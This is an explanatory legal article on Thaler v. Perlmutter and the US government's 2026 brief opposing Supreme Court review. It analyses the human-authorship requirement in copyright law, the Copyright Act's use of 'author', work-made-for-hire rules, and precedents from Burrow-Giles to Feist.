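# The US government's 2026 Supreme Court brief on AI authorship and copyright

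## The image, the refusals and the appeals

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a United States copyright case about whether a machine can be the author of a work. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, asked the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture and named his artificial intelligence (AI) system as its author. The Office refused, and two federal courts upheld the refusal in Thaler's case against Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. On 23 January 2026 Solicitor General D. John Sauer, the Justice Department official who represents the federal government in that court, filed a brief asking the justices not to hear it. They declined the case on 2 March.

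The dispute is over the human-authorship requirement, under which copyright protects a work only if a human being is its author. Because of what Thaler put on his application form, the government's position is narrower than the claim, often made in headlines about the rule, that AI-generated works cannot be copyrighted.

### The picture and the form

"A Recent Entrance to Paradise" is a dark image that looks something like a painting. The law firm Weintraub's article *Is Machine-Made Art Copyrightable?* describes two archways over railroad tracks, between walls covered in deep green, purple, blue and pink foliage, with a little cloudy sky above. *Artwork Created by Artificial Intelligence (AI) Not Eligible for Copyright*, a note from another firm, Sunstein, calls the subject a "simulated near-death experience", in which an algorithm reprocesses pictures into hallucinatory images to tell a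 story about the afterlife.

The Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022) includes the application, which Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, certified on 3 November 2018. It lists the picture as completed in 2012 and first published in May 2016. It names the author as "Creativity Machine", Thaler's name for his system, and describes what the author made as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". It lists Thaler as the copyright claimant and gives "Ownership of the machine" as the way the rights passed to him from the author.

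Abbott also ticked the box for a work made for hire. That is a work made by an employee, or commissioned under a signed agreement, whose employer or commissioner the law treats as its author. In a covering note he asked the Office to register the picture on that footing, with Thaler standing where an employer would. (The form asks for the author's domicile too. Abbott put the United States.)

Accounts of the case disagree on two details. Some reports, such as AI Law Wiki's *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026* (2026), treat the Creativity Machine as another name for DABUS, the system Thaler named as an inventor in his separate patent cases. The application and both court opinions call it only the Creativity Machine. The appeals court also dated the application to 19 May 2019, probably by mistake, since the form lists that date as the "Registration Decision Date" and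 3 November 2018 as the date of application. Guidance from the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) also dates the application to 2018.

The odd entries on the application were deliberate. Crouch (2025), in *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works*, calls the matter a test case that Thaler and Abbott set up. Thaler wanted a ruling on whether a machine could be an author. Someone who only wants a registration certificate for a machine-made picture can name themselves as the author and will probably get one.

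### What copyright gives and what registration adds

Under the Copyright Act of 1976, an author owns the copyright in an original work as soon as the author fixes it in a lasting form, such as paper, film or a computer file. No application, fee or notice is necessary. The owner has exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work and to make new works based on it. These rights generally last for the author's life plus 70 years. For a work made for hire, they last for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

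Registration is a separate step: the Copyright Office examines a claim and, if it passes, records it and issues a certificate. Sections 408 to 412 of the Act (title 17 of the United States Code) set out the scheme. Section 408 makes registration optional, but an owner who skips it gives up a good deal:

- Under section 411, the owner of a United States work generally cannot sue for infringement in federal court until the Office has registered the work or refused to.
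- Under section 412, an owner who registers only after the infringement began may lose certain monetary remedies.
- Under section 410, a certificate can serve as prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid, so that the other side has to disprove it.

Copyright exists without registration. In *Memorandum Opinion*, the first court ruling in the case, Judge Beryl Howell (2023) explained that a certificate only confirms a copyright that already exists. By the same logic, if the Office rightly refuses to register a work because it is not the kind of thing copyright covers, the work never had a copyright. Thaler's seven years of litigation over a certificate therefore concerned whether anyone owned rights in the picture.

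### Three refusals

An examiner rejected the application on 12 August 2019. The examiner wrote that the picture "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim" and cited as proof the applicant's phrase "created autonomously by machine".

An applicant who receives such a letter has three months to ask for reconsideration. The first request goes to the Office's registration staff, where a different examining attorney reviews the claim anew, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Copyright Office Review Board Reaffirms that Human Authorship is a Prerequisite*. The second goes to the Copyright Office Review Board, which makes the agency's final decision. Its members are the Register, the Office's General Counsel (or their stand-ins) and a third person whom the Register appoints.

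Abbott sent the first request in September 2019. He conceded that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship—it was autonomously generated by an AI", but he called the human-authorship requirement unconstitutional and said that neither statute nor case law supported it. The Office relied on Supreme Court opinions from 1879 and 1884, and he argued that no judge in the "Gilded Age" had been thinking about AI.

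Abbott also argued on policy grounds that copyright in machine-made works would encourage the development of better creative machines, because the people who build and own machines respond to money even though the machines do not. He added that the existing rule rewarded concealment, since the Office knew how the picture was made only because Thaler had disclosed it. He accepted that machines cannot hold property and said the copyright should go to the machine's owner. He mentioned that Thaler was also the machine's user and programmer as a further reason for Thaler to own the copyright. He did not claim that Thaler had made the picture, and Thaler later lost an argument because of that distinction.

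The Office refused again on 30 March 2020 because Thaler had given no evidence of sufficient human creative input. It cited its Compendium, the manual of registration practice that guides examiners but lacks the force of law. Abbott's second request, dated 27 May 2020, repeats the first almost word for word.

The Review Board answered on 14 February 2022, in a letter included in Thaler (2024), *Appellant's Appendix*, which Thaler later filed with the appeals court. The Office generally accepts the facts that applicants state, so the Board assumed that no human had contributed creatively. To win, Thaler therefore had to either produce evidence of a human author or persuade the Office "to depart from a century of copyright jurisprudence", and the Board found that he had done neither.

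It rejected the work-made-for-hire theory on two grounds. First, a work made for hire requires a binding employment or commission contract, and the Creativity Machine cannot make contracts. Second, the doctrine determines who owns a copyright, not whether one exists.

The Board also noted that Thaler had not relied on any human involvement, so it did not need to decide how much would be enough to earn copyright in a machine-generated work (quoted in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy). Four years later, the government was still treating that question as separate from whether a work made with no human involvement can be copyrighted.

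### Two courts

A Review Board decision is "final agency action", so anyone it harms can challenge it before a federal judge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how courts review federal agencies. The judge decides only whether the agency acted arbitrarily or contrary to law, based on the record the agency had, without new facts from either side.

Thaler sued in Washington, D.C., on 2 June 2022. He argued in his complaint that if he had listed his company as the author, the Office would have registered the same picture and nobody would have known that an AI system made it. The Board had already replied that applicants who mislead the Office do so at their peril. That threatens only applicants who get caught, and it does not really address Thaler's point that the Office has no means of checking.

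Howell ruled for the government on 18 August 2023. She held that United States copyright law "protects only works of human creation" and that human authorship is "a bedrock requirement of copyright". Since the picture never had a copyright, she did not need to assess Thaler's theories of how one might have passed to him.

In his court papers, Thaler now described the picture's origins differently, saying that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and that the system worked only at his direction. This was potentially a much stronger claim, because a person who directs a tool may well be an author. Howell would not consider it because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office three times, and a court reviewing an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot decide the case on facts the agency never had.

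Thaler appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, where three judges heard argument in September 2024. The panel affirmed the lower court's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025. Writing for the panel, Judge Patricia Millett held that the Copyright Act covers a work only if a human being authored it "in the first instance". She based this on the wording of the statute as a whole and on the Copyright Office's practice before Congress passed it.

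Millett kept the ruling narrow. She declined to decide the government's argument that the Constitution itself demands a human author, because the statute was enough to settle the case. She also declined to decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. Howell had found that he gave up that argument before the Office, and he contested that finding in only one sentence of his opening brief on appeal. Millett wrote that the requirement does not stop anyone from copyrighting work made with the assistance of AI, so long as the author is a person. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reported that the court had not categorically ruled out registration for AI-generated works.

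No examiner or judge investigated how "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" was made. Everyone who ruled on it took Thaler's first account as true. The case is therefore good authority on what follows when an applicant disclaims all human creativity, but not on whether Thaler's disclaimer was accurate or what would follow from a less complete one.

On 12 May 2025 the appeals court refused to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court.

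### The petition and the brief

The Supreme Court was the only court left to appeal to, and it chooses its cases. A losing party asks it to review a lower court's decision by petitioning for a writ of certiorari. At least four of the nine justices must vote to grant the petition, and the Court may refuse without giving reasons. A petitioner therefore has to show more than a lower court's error, usually by arguing that the appeals courts disagree with one another, that the ruling conflicts with the Court's own precedents, or that the question is too important to wait.

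Thaler filed his petition on 9 October 2025, after the Chief Justice had extended the deadline. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, he asked the justices whether copyright can cover works that an AI system outputs "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". He presented his earlier disclaimer of any traditional contribution as an advantage, arguing that it left no facts in dispute and so the Court could go straight to the law. Yet he also told the justices that he had "built, used, and owned" the system, and that the Office had refused him solely because it thought he had used too much AI.

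The side that won in the lower court answers such a petition with a brief in opposition, arguing that the Supreme Court should not take the case. A brief on the merits comes only after the Court has agreed to hear a case. The writer of a brief in opposition will usually defend the ruling, but has an equally strong interest in making the case look small by arguing that the law is settled, the courts do not conflict and the facts are unusual. Sauer therefore had good reason to describe the dispute as narrowly as he could. He filed his brief on 23 January 2026, according to the case file in SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026).

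In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer and his colleagues frame the question presented narrowly, asking only whether the lower court was right about "an image for which no human author had been identified". The question does not mention artificial intelligence. They argue from the wording of the Copyright Act that "only a human being can be the 'author' of a copyrightable work", and that the Office was entitled to refuse Thaler because, by his own account, this image had no such author.

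Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, the law firm that explained the reconsideration procedure, headed its note on the 2023 ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, "AI Output is Not Copyrightable". That heading is about how a work was made, while the government's thesis is about who can be an author. A picture produced by an AI system may still have a human author if a person controlled enough of what it expresses.

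The headline is accurate for a work that a machine produced with no human creative contribution, which the government agrees gets no copyright. It is wrong if "AI-generated" includes everything people make using AI. The Department of Justice told the Court that the case raises no "broader question" about works people make using AI, and pointed out that the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025. According to the department, Thaler lost because he named the machine as the author and disavowed any creative role in the image, not because of the amount of AI involved.

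Thaler might still have lost if he had put his own name on the form and disclosed how he used the machine. The Office would then have asked how much control he had over what the picture looks like, a test it calls creative control. It has also refused human applicants for failing that test.

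## How the brief reads the word "author" in the Copyright Act

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" and makes the author their first owner. Section 101 defines terms such as "children", "widow" and "machine", but not "author", so both sides had to argue from the rest of the text.

In the appeals court, Thaler cited a 2023 Merriam-Webster entry that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", which a machine arguably does. In his petition, he also argued that Congress knew how to write exclusions, because section 102(b) denies copyright to ideas, procedures, systems and discoveries. Congress did not exclude the work of nonhumans, so in his view it must have meant to include it.

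That argument is weaker than it looks, because Section 102(b) limits what the copyright in a work of authorship covers and doesn't affect what counts as a work of authorship. Millett also noted that federal copyright extends only as far as Congress has provided by statute. A claimant therefore has to show that the statute's words cover the work, even if nothing in the statute excludes it.

The government relied on a standard method for interpreting undefined words. Courts start from a word's ordinary meaning and read it in the context of the whole statute. They work out what the word must refer to for each provision that uses it to make sense, and choose the meaning that fits best. They also presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an act. Millett checked the result by substituting "machine" for "author", which would give the Act rules about a machine's widow, children and domicile.

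Thaler's petition quotes the same principle, that words should be read in their place in the overall statutory scheme. The two sides disagree about which parts of the scheme matter.

### The six provisions

The Department of Justice lists six provisions, all taken from Millett's opinion, that it says make sense only if authors are human. Some support that reading much more strongly than others.

Under section 201(a), copyright "vests initially" in the author. An author must therefore be able to own property, which a machine cannot do. This creates a difficulty for Thaler, who wanted the copyright for himself and not for the Creativity Machine, because section 201(a) gives it to the author first.

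The provision does not prove that authors are human, though, because companies also own property. The law can also grant or withhold the capacity to own property. In the nineteenth century, married women wrote books that qualified for copyright, even though the law barred them from owning it. Millett raised that history herself, citing an 1892 case in which the Supreme Court recognized a Mrs. Terhune as the author of her book. Yet a few pages earlier, she had written that an entity that cannot own property "cannot be an author under the statute". The two statements are consistent only if the earlier one is limited to the present Act.

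Section 302(a), which sets the usual term at the author's life plus 70 years, is better evidence because it presupposes an author who lives and dies. If the author never died, the 70 years would never start, and the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright only for "limited Times". Section 302(e) might fill the gap in practice, though its presumption of death is an odd fit for software. Under that section, after 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, a user can generally presume that the author is long dead if the Copyright Office's records do not suggest otherwise.

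The life-based term was also an important part of the 1976 Act. In the House Report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Duration of copyright*, the committee recorded that authors had called this term their most important goal. It justified the longer protection partly by rising life expectancy. But Congress made exceptions to the term, which pose a difficulty for the government, and Thaler relies on them.

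The provision about heirs comes from section 203. An author who has sold or licensed a copyright can usually cancel the deal during a five-year window that opens 35 years later. If the author has died, this right belongs to the surviving spouse, children and grandchildren. Machines have none of these, but the department quotes only part of the list. Under the full text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, the right goes to the author's executor, administrator, personal representative or trustee if no such relatives are living. Congress added this fallback in 1998, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Execution of transfers of copyright ownership*. The Act therefore expressly provides for authors who leave no family. An executor still acts for someone who has died, so section 203 suggests that authors are mortal, but section 302(a) had already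 established that.

Section 204(a), on signatures, gives the least support to the department's reading of "author". The department describes it as requiring the owner to sign a document when transferring a copyright. That rule is about owners, so it applies equally to an heir or a publisher who wrote none of the work. The department also leaves out that the owner's "duly authorized agent" may sign instead, and that transfers by operation of law need no signature. Companies routinely sign through agents. A machine could not appoint an agent, but only because it lacks legal capacity, which is the same point made about property.

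The nationality argument is not much better. Section 104(a) protects unpublished works "without regard to the nationality or domicile of the author", and the department infers from this that every author has a nationality or a domicile. But if nationality is irrelevant under the rule, the rule can also apply to an author who has none. Section 104(a) would not cover Thaler's picture anyway, because his application lists it as published in 2016.

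The Act's text is less helpful to the government on published works, for which an author's nationality can matter. Section 104(b), reproduced in *17 U.S.C. §§ 103, 104, 105. Subject matter of copyright*, lists stateless persons as qualifying authors, along with any "sovereign authority" of a country that shares a copyright treaty with the United States. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II*, an older edition of its registration manual, gives a Norwegian government ministry and a Canadian province as examples of such an authority. Congress's list of possible authors therefore includes entities that are not human beings. Thaler does not mention this in his petition or his later reply.

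The last of the six is section 101's definition of a joint work, which the department misquotes. *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text in the U.S. Code, defines it as a work prepared by two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole". The department's brief describes the parts as "separable or independent", which is nearly the opposite.

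The House Report on ownership, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, explains that the actual wording covers both the inseparable parts of a novel or painting and the interdependent words and music of a song. Congress used "separate and independent" to describe the contributions to a collective work, such as a magazine or an anthology, which the committee contrasted with a joint work. Millett had quoted the definition correctly, so the department introduced the mistake itself.

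The mistake does not weaken the argument, which depends on the word "intention". The committee called intention the "touchstone" of a joint work, and Millett wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". Her remark is about what machines are, unlike the points about property and signatures, which concern a legal status that Congress could change. But the definition of a joint work requires this intention only of people who work together, and sets no test for an author who works alone. Her premise may also become outdated. She accepted that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, and left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office. Her example of a far more capable machine was the android Data from *Star Trek*.

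### Machines as tools, and authors without heirs

Millett made a seventh point, which the department left off its list. Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as equipment. Under the Act, people perceive a copy of a work "directly or with the aid of a machine or device", and a computer program is a set of instructions for bringing about a certain result. Under section 117, a machine has an owner, who can have it serviced and repaired. If "author" also covered machines, the Act would treat the same object as an author in one section and as the author's equipment in another.

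The Act defines "device", "machine" and "process" together, each as one "now known or later developed". Congress therefore expected machines that it could not foresee, and still grouped them with devices and processes. This is better evidence than the rules on heirs or signatures because it concerns machines directly. It is limited, however, because many of the passages that use these terms are about copying, playing or displaying existing works, and Congress had no reason there to consider whether a machine might originate a work.

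Many human authors would fail at least one of the six tests, because they have no children, for example, or no fixed home. Millett answered that no single provision states a necessary condition for authorship. She argued from the Act as a whole that human beings in general have all the attributes it gives to authors, and that machines have none of them. Similarly, a pension scheme that provides for widows can have unmarried members, but its rules still indicate that its members are people.

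Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, responded on 9 February 2026 in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. He calls the provisions on lifespans and heirs "unremarkable" because many authors have historically been natural persons (the legal term for human beings), and Congress wrote rules to suit them. In his view, those rules do not settle what happens when a work has no traditional human author.

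This is a fair answer to any one provision, but it is harder to maintain against all of them together, because a copyright needs a first owner and an expiry date. If the ordinary rules do not fit machines, Thaler has to find others that do. He looks for them in the parts of the Act that deal with authors who are not natural persons.

### Anonymous works and "legal entities"

The Act's first definition is of an "anonymous work", one on whose copies or phonorecords (physical sound recordings) "no natural person is identified as author". Crouch asks in *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight* why Congress would need a category for works that identify no natural person as author if it assumed that every author is a natural person. Abbott argues that a Congress concerned only with people who hide their names would have described exactly that, and that the wording it chose "plainly encompasses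 non-human authorship".

The government's brief does not address this argument about the definition, which Abbott first made in the reply. Thaler's petition had quoted the rule on how long copyright in anonymous works lasts, but had not argued from the definition.

The text still supplies a good answer. As the House committee explained, whether a work is anonymous depends on what the copies reveal, not on who made it. A novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even if everyone in the author's family knows who wrote it. Section 302(c) confirms that Congress had unnamed people in mind. If someone later records an anonymous author's identity with the Copyright Office, the copyright switches from a fixed term to one based on "the life of the author". Nobody could calculate that term if the author were the Creativity Machine.

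Abbott is still right that the words "natural person" suggest the author named on a copy might be another kind of person, such as a company. Congress used a similar qualifier in section 201(e), which protects an "individual author" against governments that try to seize a copyright. If every author were an individual, the word "individual" would be unnecessary. But the department already accepts that companies can be authors in law, and the definition gives no sign that a machine can. It only classifies works that already qualify for copyright, based on what appears on their copies.

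The reply's other new argument depends heavily on leaving out words from the statute. Abbott argues that Congress "directly" recognized nonhuman authors when it defined a "United States work" as one whose authors may be "legal entities with headquarters in" the United States. That definition applies only for purposes of section 411, the rule about registering before suing. In both of the clauses Abbott quotes, the words about legal entities also cover only audiovisual works, such as films, and he replaces that limit with an ellipsis each time.

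The House committee observed that the people who work on a motion picture are usually "employees for hire", which makes the studio the film's author in law. Unlike the Creativity Machine, which is property, a studio is also a legal entity with a headquarters.

Even with the missing words restored, the definition of a United States work contradicts one sentence in the government's brief. Quoting Millett, the government told the Court that Congress did not use "the word 'author' by itself to cover non-human entities". Congress did so in that definition, and again in section 104(b), which counts sovereign authorities among the authors. The government can explain both passages, because section 201(b) treats an employer as the author "for purposes of this title", so other sections of title 17 can call it an author without further comment. But that explanation doesn't support the claim that Congress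 never used the word this way.

### The fixed terms

Section 302(c) sets a fixed term of 95 or 120 years for works made for hire, regardless of anyone's lifespan. Thaler argues in his petition that Congress separated the term from any life "because works for hire can be created by nonhuman entities". Although the department had a chance to respond, it does not address this inference directly. It mentions the fixed term in its summary of the Act and answers only the broader claim about work made for hire.

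Millett did address the fixed terms, reading them as an approximation of how long a human might live. The House Report partly supports her reading. The committee wrote that the special terms "approximate, on the average" the ordinary term, which in the 1976 bill was life plus 50 years. The fixed terms were then 75 and 100 years. When Congress lengthened copyright in 1998, it added 20 years to all three figures, which kept the differences between them the same.

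The same report helps Thaler a little. The committee explained that the Act needed a special term for cases "where the 'author' is not an individual". The quotation marks around "author" suggest that the committee thought this use stretched the word, but it did allow for a legal author that is not a human being.

Section 302(c) covers anonymous works, pseudonymous works and works made for hire, but has no category for machine-made works. Every other new work gets a term based on the life of its author or, if it has joint authors, the last of them to die. Thaler's picture therefore had to fit one of those three categories, and he chose work made for hire.

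### How a company becomes an author

A work made for hire can be an employee's work or a commissioned one, but a commissioned work qualifies only if it is for one of nine listed uses, such as a translation, an atlas or part of a film. Thaler relies on the employee provision. He would have had trouble with the commission provision even if the Creativity Machine could sign the necessary agreement, because a free-standing picture is not one of the nine uses.

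Section 201(b) provides that the employer or commissioning party of a work made for hire "is considered the author for purposes of this title" and owns the copyright, unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing about ownership. Courts routinely apply this rule to companies, and Thaler cites decisions involving Marvel and Fox. He adds that a company can register such a work without disclosing that any human took part.

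The government's answer depends on the word "considered", which it says "does the critical work", a phrase it takes from Millett. If companies were authors in the ordinary sense, Congress could have written that the employer is the author. Lawmakers usually write that one thing is "considered" another because it isn't actually that other thing. On this account, a human being creates the work, and the law immediately treats the employer as its author.

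The government reads "considered" sensibly but infers slightly more from it than the word supports. "Considered" shows that the employer need not be the real creator, but not that the real creator must be human, since Congress could just as easily have "considered" a machine's owner to be the author of what the machine makes. Millett had to go back to section 102(a) to establish that the creator must be human. That section protects only "works of authorship", whether or not they were made for hire, and she had already concluded from the rest of the Act that authorship is human. The argument about "considered" therefore depends on the reading of the whole statute and adds only a little to it.

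Millett's description of authorship "transferring" to the employer is also imprecise. The House committee treated the employer as the initial owner, so nothing passes from the employee.

Digital Law Online's *Copyright Law and Practice* describes an early proposal for revising copyright law under which the employer would have owned all the rights but would not have been the author. Congress instead gave employers the status of author. This supports Abbott's objection to treating "considered" as a word that merely lets a company own a copyright. It does not support his argument about machines, because both versions of the rule require an employee or a commissioned creator to produce the work.

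The department's main proposition, that only a human being can be the author of a copyrightable work, is too broad because a company can be the author for every purpose in title 17. Millett's wording, that a human being must author the work "in the first instance", is more exact.

### Why a machine is not an employee

According to the department, a nonhuman creator can neither enter into an employment relationship nor sign a written agreement, so its work cannot qualify as a work made for hire under either part of the definition. The Review Board had already given Thaler a similar reason, finding that the Creativity Machine could not make contracts.

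Thaler replies that his machine could be an employee "solely for purposes of the Act". He has some support from *Horror Inc. v. Miller*, a 2021 dispute over a screenwriter, in which a federal appeals court held that "employee" can have one meaning in copyright law and another in labor law. The court applied a test from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 Supreme Court case about a sculptor. An important factor in that test is how far the hiring party controls the work. Thaler says he had "total control" over the Creativity Machine, more than *Reid* requires of an employer.

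The question in both cases was which kind of worker a person was. The *Reid* test separates employees from independent contractors and assumes a person who could be either. It doesn't make a machine an employee. Total control, if anything, is a reason to call the machine a tool. A photographer has total control over a camera, and the law treats the photographer as the author without treating the camera as an employee. If Thaler had that kind of control over what the picture expresses, his natural claim was that he made it himself, and the courts held that he had given up that claim.

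One passage in *Reid* looks better for him. The Supreme Court found that the sculpture in the case was not a work made for hire, but added that the organization that commissioned it might still be a joint author. The organization would then be an author even though the sculptor was not its employee. But an organization can contribute to a sculpture only through the people who act for it, so the example still depends on human creators.

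To see how the two readings differ, suppose a greeting-card company employs an illustrator who draws a fox in 2026 as part of her job, and the company publishes the card in 2027. The drawing is a work of authorship because she created it. Because she is an employee, section 201(b) treats the company as the author, and the company owns the copyright. The copyright lasts until 2122, 95 years from publication, because that comes sooner than 120 years from creation. The illustrator's lifespan doesn't affect the term, and neither she nor her heirs can later cancel the company's rights, because section 203 excludes works made for hire.

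Now suppose the company leaves an image generator running overnight with no creative input from anyone, and it produces an identical fox. On the government's reading, there is no copyright. No human created the fox, so it is not a work of authorship, and there is no employee through whom the company could claim it. Section 201(b) can make the company the author only of a work that already qualifies for protection. On Thaler's reading, the generator is the employee, the company is considered the author, and the copyright again lasts until 2122.

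If the illustrator uses the generator as part of her job and controls enough of what the fox looks like, she has made an AI-assisted work. The government accepts that such a work can have a human author. The company would then own the copyright in her contribution, just as it does in her drawing.

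## Court precedent and Copyright Office practice as evidence of what "author" means

The wording of the Act favors a human author, but Congress never explicitly required one. Both sides also argue about what "author" already meant when Congress used the word in 1976. The Department of Justice relies on Supreme Court decisions, starting with an 1884 case about a photograph, and on the Copyright Office's practice since the 1960s. Abbott replies that the Court naturally used human terms in cases about human authors, and that an agency's opinion isn't law.

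### The photograph of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait titled "Oscar Wilde No. 18". The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company put 85,000 copies of it on sale. Sarony sued and won $610, and the company appealed. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, in 1884.

Congress had already made photographs eligible for copyright, and the company argued that Congress had no power to do so. The Constitution lets Congress give "Authors" exclusive rights in their "Writings", and the company said that a photograph was not a writing and had no author. It argued that a painter or engraver has an idea and gives it form, whereas a photographer uses chemicals and machinery to reproduce an existing object on a plate as accurately as possible.

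Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the Court, used a dictionary's definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin; originator; maker". He held that writings include all the forms that give visible expression to "the ideas in the mind of the author". Congress could therefore protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author".

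Sarony's portrait met that condition because, as the trial court had found, he posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted, all from "his own original mental conception". Miller did not extend the ruling to every photograph. He wrote that the company's description might be true of ordinary photographs, and said of that question, "we decide nothing".

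Thaler presents Burrow-Giles as the last time a technology transformed copyright, when the Court stretched "writing" to cover photography, and he asks the justices to do the same for AI. Justice Miller was open to new technology, and thought Congress had left photographs out of an 1802 statute only because they had not yet been invented. But Congress had added photographs by the time the Court ruled, and the Court only upheld that decision, whereas Thaler asks the Court to act before Congress does.

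Millett slightly overstates the general rule she draws from this history, that copyright has grown to cover new technologies at Congress's direction. In a passage that Thaler quotes, the House committee behind the 1976 Act wrote that some new forms, including electronic music and computer programs, had counted as copyrightable from the outset without new legislation. But the committee was describing new kinds of work. A composer who uses a synthesizer is still a human author, so the passage does not show that courts can also recognize a new kind of author.

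The department reads the 1884 decision as requiring a human creator, and the facts fit that reading better. If an attractive picture from a machine had been enough, Miller would not have needed the findings about costume, pose and light. But nobody in the case claimed that the camera was the author, so the Court did not need to reject that idea. The decision mainly establishes what a person who uses a machine must contribute, which helps people who make AI-assisted works but not an applicant who disclaimed any such contribution.

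Both sides also quote the company's losing argument as if it were the Court's reasoning. The department says the Court contrasted original art with the "merely mechanical" use of a device. Abbott says the Court protected a photograph even though the photograph "is the mere mechanical reproduction" of an object. Both phrases come from Miller's summary of the company's argument. The mistake matters more for Abbott, because the Court protected Sarony's portrait on the ground that it was not merely mechanical.

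Miller ended his opinion by relying on an English case from the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team and registered themselves as the authors. They lost because the author was the man who took the picture. One of the English judges described an author as "the inventive or master mind", a phrase that Thaler quotes with approval. But the case works against him, because the losing side owned the business and had arranged for the photograph. Section 201(b) would now make an American employer the author in that situation, but only because a human employee took the picture.

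### Originality, creation and method

Thaler relies mainly on *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, a 1991 decision about a telephone directory. The Court called originality the "sine qua non", or essential condition, of copyright and described the necessary level of creativity as "extremely low". Thaler argues that the Copyright Office has made humanity the essential condition instead. The department does not cite *Feist*. Howell applied the same Latin phrase to "human creativity" in her 2023 opinion.

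*Feist* does not help Thaler much, because originality is a relation between a work and its author. Thaler quotes a treatise that requires a work to be the "product of the independent efforts of the author". The low threshold for originality concerns how much an author must contribute and does not settle who can be an author. Thaler says it is undisputed that the picture "owes its origin" to him, but he named the Creativity Machine as its author on his application.

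He also quotes the remark in *Feist* that "copyright rewards originality, not effort". That fits poorly with his argument that refusing copyright would discourage investment in AI, because under *Feist* years of work on a machine don't make its pictures original.

The department next cites *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the case about the sculptor, in which the Court wrote that an author is generally "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The word "person" proves little, since in law it can include a company, and the same sentence calls the author a "party". The Court also had no reason to consider machines in that dispute. Howell's quotations from two other Supreme Court cases, *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) and *Goldstein v. California* (1973), have the same weakness. Abbott's point about human-centered language is a good answer to all three.

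*Reid* is more useful against Thaler's own claim to the copyright. If the author is whoever turned an idea into a fixed expression, a person does not become the author by owning the machine that did it.

Thaler's boldest use of precedent involves *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*, a 2017 case about the decoration on cheerleading uniforms. Clothing is a "useful article", and copyright covers the features of its design only if they can exist separately from its practical function. The Court held that "the creator's design methods, purposes, and reasons" are irrelevant to that test, which depends on how people perceive the article and the feature.

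Thaler concedes that the Court was interpreting specific language about useful articles, but he argues that its rule must apply more broadly. The test for a useful article involves imagining the decoration on its own, as an ordinary picture. He reasons that if the method of making a picture does not matter when the picture is on a uniform, it cannot matter when the picture is on paper. He concludes that the Copyright Office is wrong to be "policing" how artists work.

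The department answers that the case was about separating a design from a useful article, not about who can be an author. That is the better reading. Even if a stripe can be separated from a uniform, a designer who copied it from someone else gets no copyright in it. Copyright law has to consider how a work was made, because a traced drawing can look exactly like the original.

In the 1884 decision, Miller described in detail how Sarony made the portrait, and the Supreme Court considered it important that a photographer whose copyright is in dispute prove the facts of "intellectual production, of thought, and conception". This contradicts Abbott's further claim, in his reply, that the decision required courts to disregard the means of production.

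### Luck and the camera

Thaler's argument about control is stronger. The Copyright Office's Compendium excludes works from a machine that operates "randomly or automatically" without human creative input, but Thaler points out that courts have long protected accidental results. In *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about copies of paintings, Judge Jerome Frank wrote that if a copyist's hand slips because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder and produces a distinguishable variation, the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corp.* (1945), the same appeals court had doubted that anyone could easily separate what a genius intended from what was inadvertent.

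The department discusses neither case. Both involve a person who was already making something when chance affected the result. They would help an artist who noticed a happy accident in a machine's output and claimed it as part of a work, but Thaler told the Copyright Office that the machine had made the whole picture autonomously.

He also argues that photography could not survive a strict test of control. The modern cases are generous to photographers:

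- In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), a federal trial court accepted that a person can create a worthwhile photograph "by being at the right place at the right time".
- In *Cruz v. Cox Media Group* (2020), another trial court protected an amateur's picture of a terrorism suspect's arrest. The man had noticed a commotion and chosen his moment.
- In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2000), an appeals court adopted the view that almost any photograph can qualify through the photographer's choice of subject, angle, lighting and timing.

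Together, these courts have largely answered the question Miller left open about ordinary photographs. The department responds that nobody in the cases had named a camera as the sole author. This is enough to defeat Thaler, because the courts could point to a person who had created something. Thaler adds that he would be the author of photographs he took at random all day "without any rhyme or reason", but he cites no case that goes that far.

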